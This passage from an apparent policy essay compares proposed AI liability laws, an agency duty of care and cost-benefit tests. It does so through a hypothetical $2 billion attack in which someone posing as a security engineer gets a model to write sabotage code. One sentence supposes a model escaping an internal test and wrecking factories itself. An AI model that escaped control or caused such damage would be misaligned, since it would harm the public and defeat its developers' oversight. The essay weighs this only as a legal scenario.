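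To qualify, a developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It must also warn professionals about known weaknesses. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and it loses its immunity if its failure to do so causes harm. Immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

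According to the bill's findings, unclear liability is slowing the use of AI in medicine, law and finance, and professionals have a duty to understand their tools. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads a certain type of scan can check those scans personally. But the bill defines errors to include false output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so it protects developers in many cases where negligence law would hold them responsible. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor may have followed every professional rule and so owe nothing.

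### A duty that an agency enforces

Congress could instead tell a federal agency to enforce a duty of care. A court usually has to wait for an injury, but an agency could order a developer to test a model for longer or delay its release before anyone is hurt. Senators discussed a duty of care in September 2026, and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act and a House draft of October 2026 are part of the same debate.

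The law would still have to define what counts as reasonable. One possible definition is the test in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, under which a developer's precautions are reasonable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer meets the test because the benefits exceed the expected harm of $2 billion. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk. The Hand formula would require the safeguard because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the bill's definition, taken by itself, would not.

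The definition can also be stricter than the Hand formula. If the same model brought only $1 billion of benefits, its developer would fail the test even after installing the safeguard, because the remaining expected harm would equal the benefits. An agency could first ask whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost and then whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but it would need the same missing probabilities for both tests.

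Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Weil argues that nobody knows how to write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability. Both objections are stronger against detailed rules than against a general duty of care, which an agency could apply to each model separately. But a developer might then not know what the agency would accept until after training the model.

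If a federal law tied the duty of care to an agency's requirements, a developer that met them could defeat a negligence claim, even if a jury would have expected more. An appeals court tied the duty to federal radiation limits after the Three Mile Island accident. If Congress did not change state tort law, the agency's approval would usually be evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but not proof.

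California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 already give courts and agencies some of the evidence they would need. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practices. Victims could use the framework to show which precautions a developer knew about, and incident reports to show when it learned of a danger. The developer could use the same documents to show that it had kept its promises.

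### A certified developer and $2 billion of damage

Suppose an attacker poses as a security engineer and gets a frontier model to write code that wrecks machinery at several hundred factories. Nobody is hurt, but the attack does $1.6 billion of damage to machinery and buildings, and customers whose own property is undamaged lose another $400 million of business. The developer has $50 billion of assets, has published all its safety reports and holds a valid certificate from an approved organisation. The victims can prove that the model's help caused the damage.

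The table assumes that a court would award nothing for the customers' lost business and that each measure has become law.

| Measure | Developer owes if it took reasonable care | Developer owes if it was careless, but not grossly so |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with the audit as evidence under SB 813 | Nothing | $1.6 billion |
| ARCH Act | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Ball's scheme with full protection | Nothing | Nothing |
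| Ball's scheme with protection only up to $500 million | Nothing | $1.6 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing | Nothing |
| RISE Act | Nothing | $1.6 billion |
| Agency duty that leaves tort law unchanged | Nothing | $1.6 billion, plus any penalty |

The certificate has no effect under the ARCH Act because liability does not depend on how carefully the developer behaved. Under SB 813, it could help persuade a jury. The RISE Act makes no difference because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. A penalty alone would do little for the victims, since it would normally go to the government, and a $1 million penalty like the one in SB 53 would be only 0.05% of the $2 billion.

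SB 3444 treats careless developers better when they cause more damage. If the attack had caused $900 million of property damage, which is below the bill's threshold, the developer would have owed the full amount, but at $1.6 billion it owes nothing. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that the disaster was larger than the victims claimed. Under Ball's optional threshold, by contrast, developers lose protection as the damage grows.

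Whether a statute protects the developer also depends on how the harm happened. If the model had escaped from an internal test and wrecked the factories itself, Ball's scheme would not protect the developer, but SB 3444 still could. If a licensed engineer had relied on the model's false calculations while advising the factories' owners, the RISE Act could protect the developer. The owners would then have to sue the engineer, who almost certainly could not pay $1.6 billion.

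The ARCH Act might not apply if the same $2 billion loss consisted of $900 million of property damage and $1.1 billion of lost business. The property damage would be below the threshold, and most factories are not critical infrastructure. The victims would then have to prove negligence.

Even where the Act applied, a smaller developer might not be able to pay. If the company had only $500 million, the victims of the original attack could collect less than a third of the $1.6 billion from it. They could pursue any other frontier developer that had helped build the model. If there was none, they would lose the remaining $1.1 billion, because the Act did not require the company to carry insurance.
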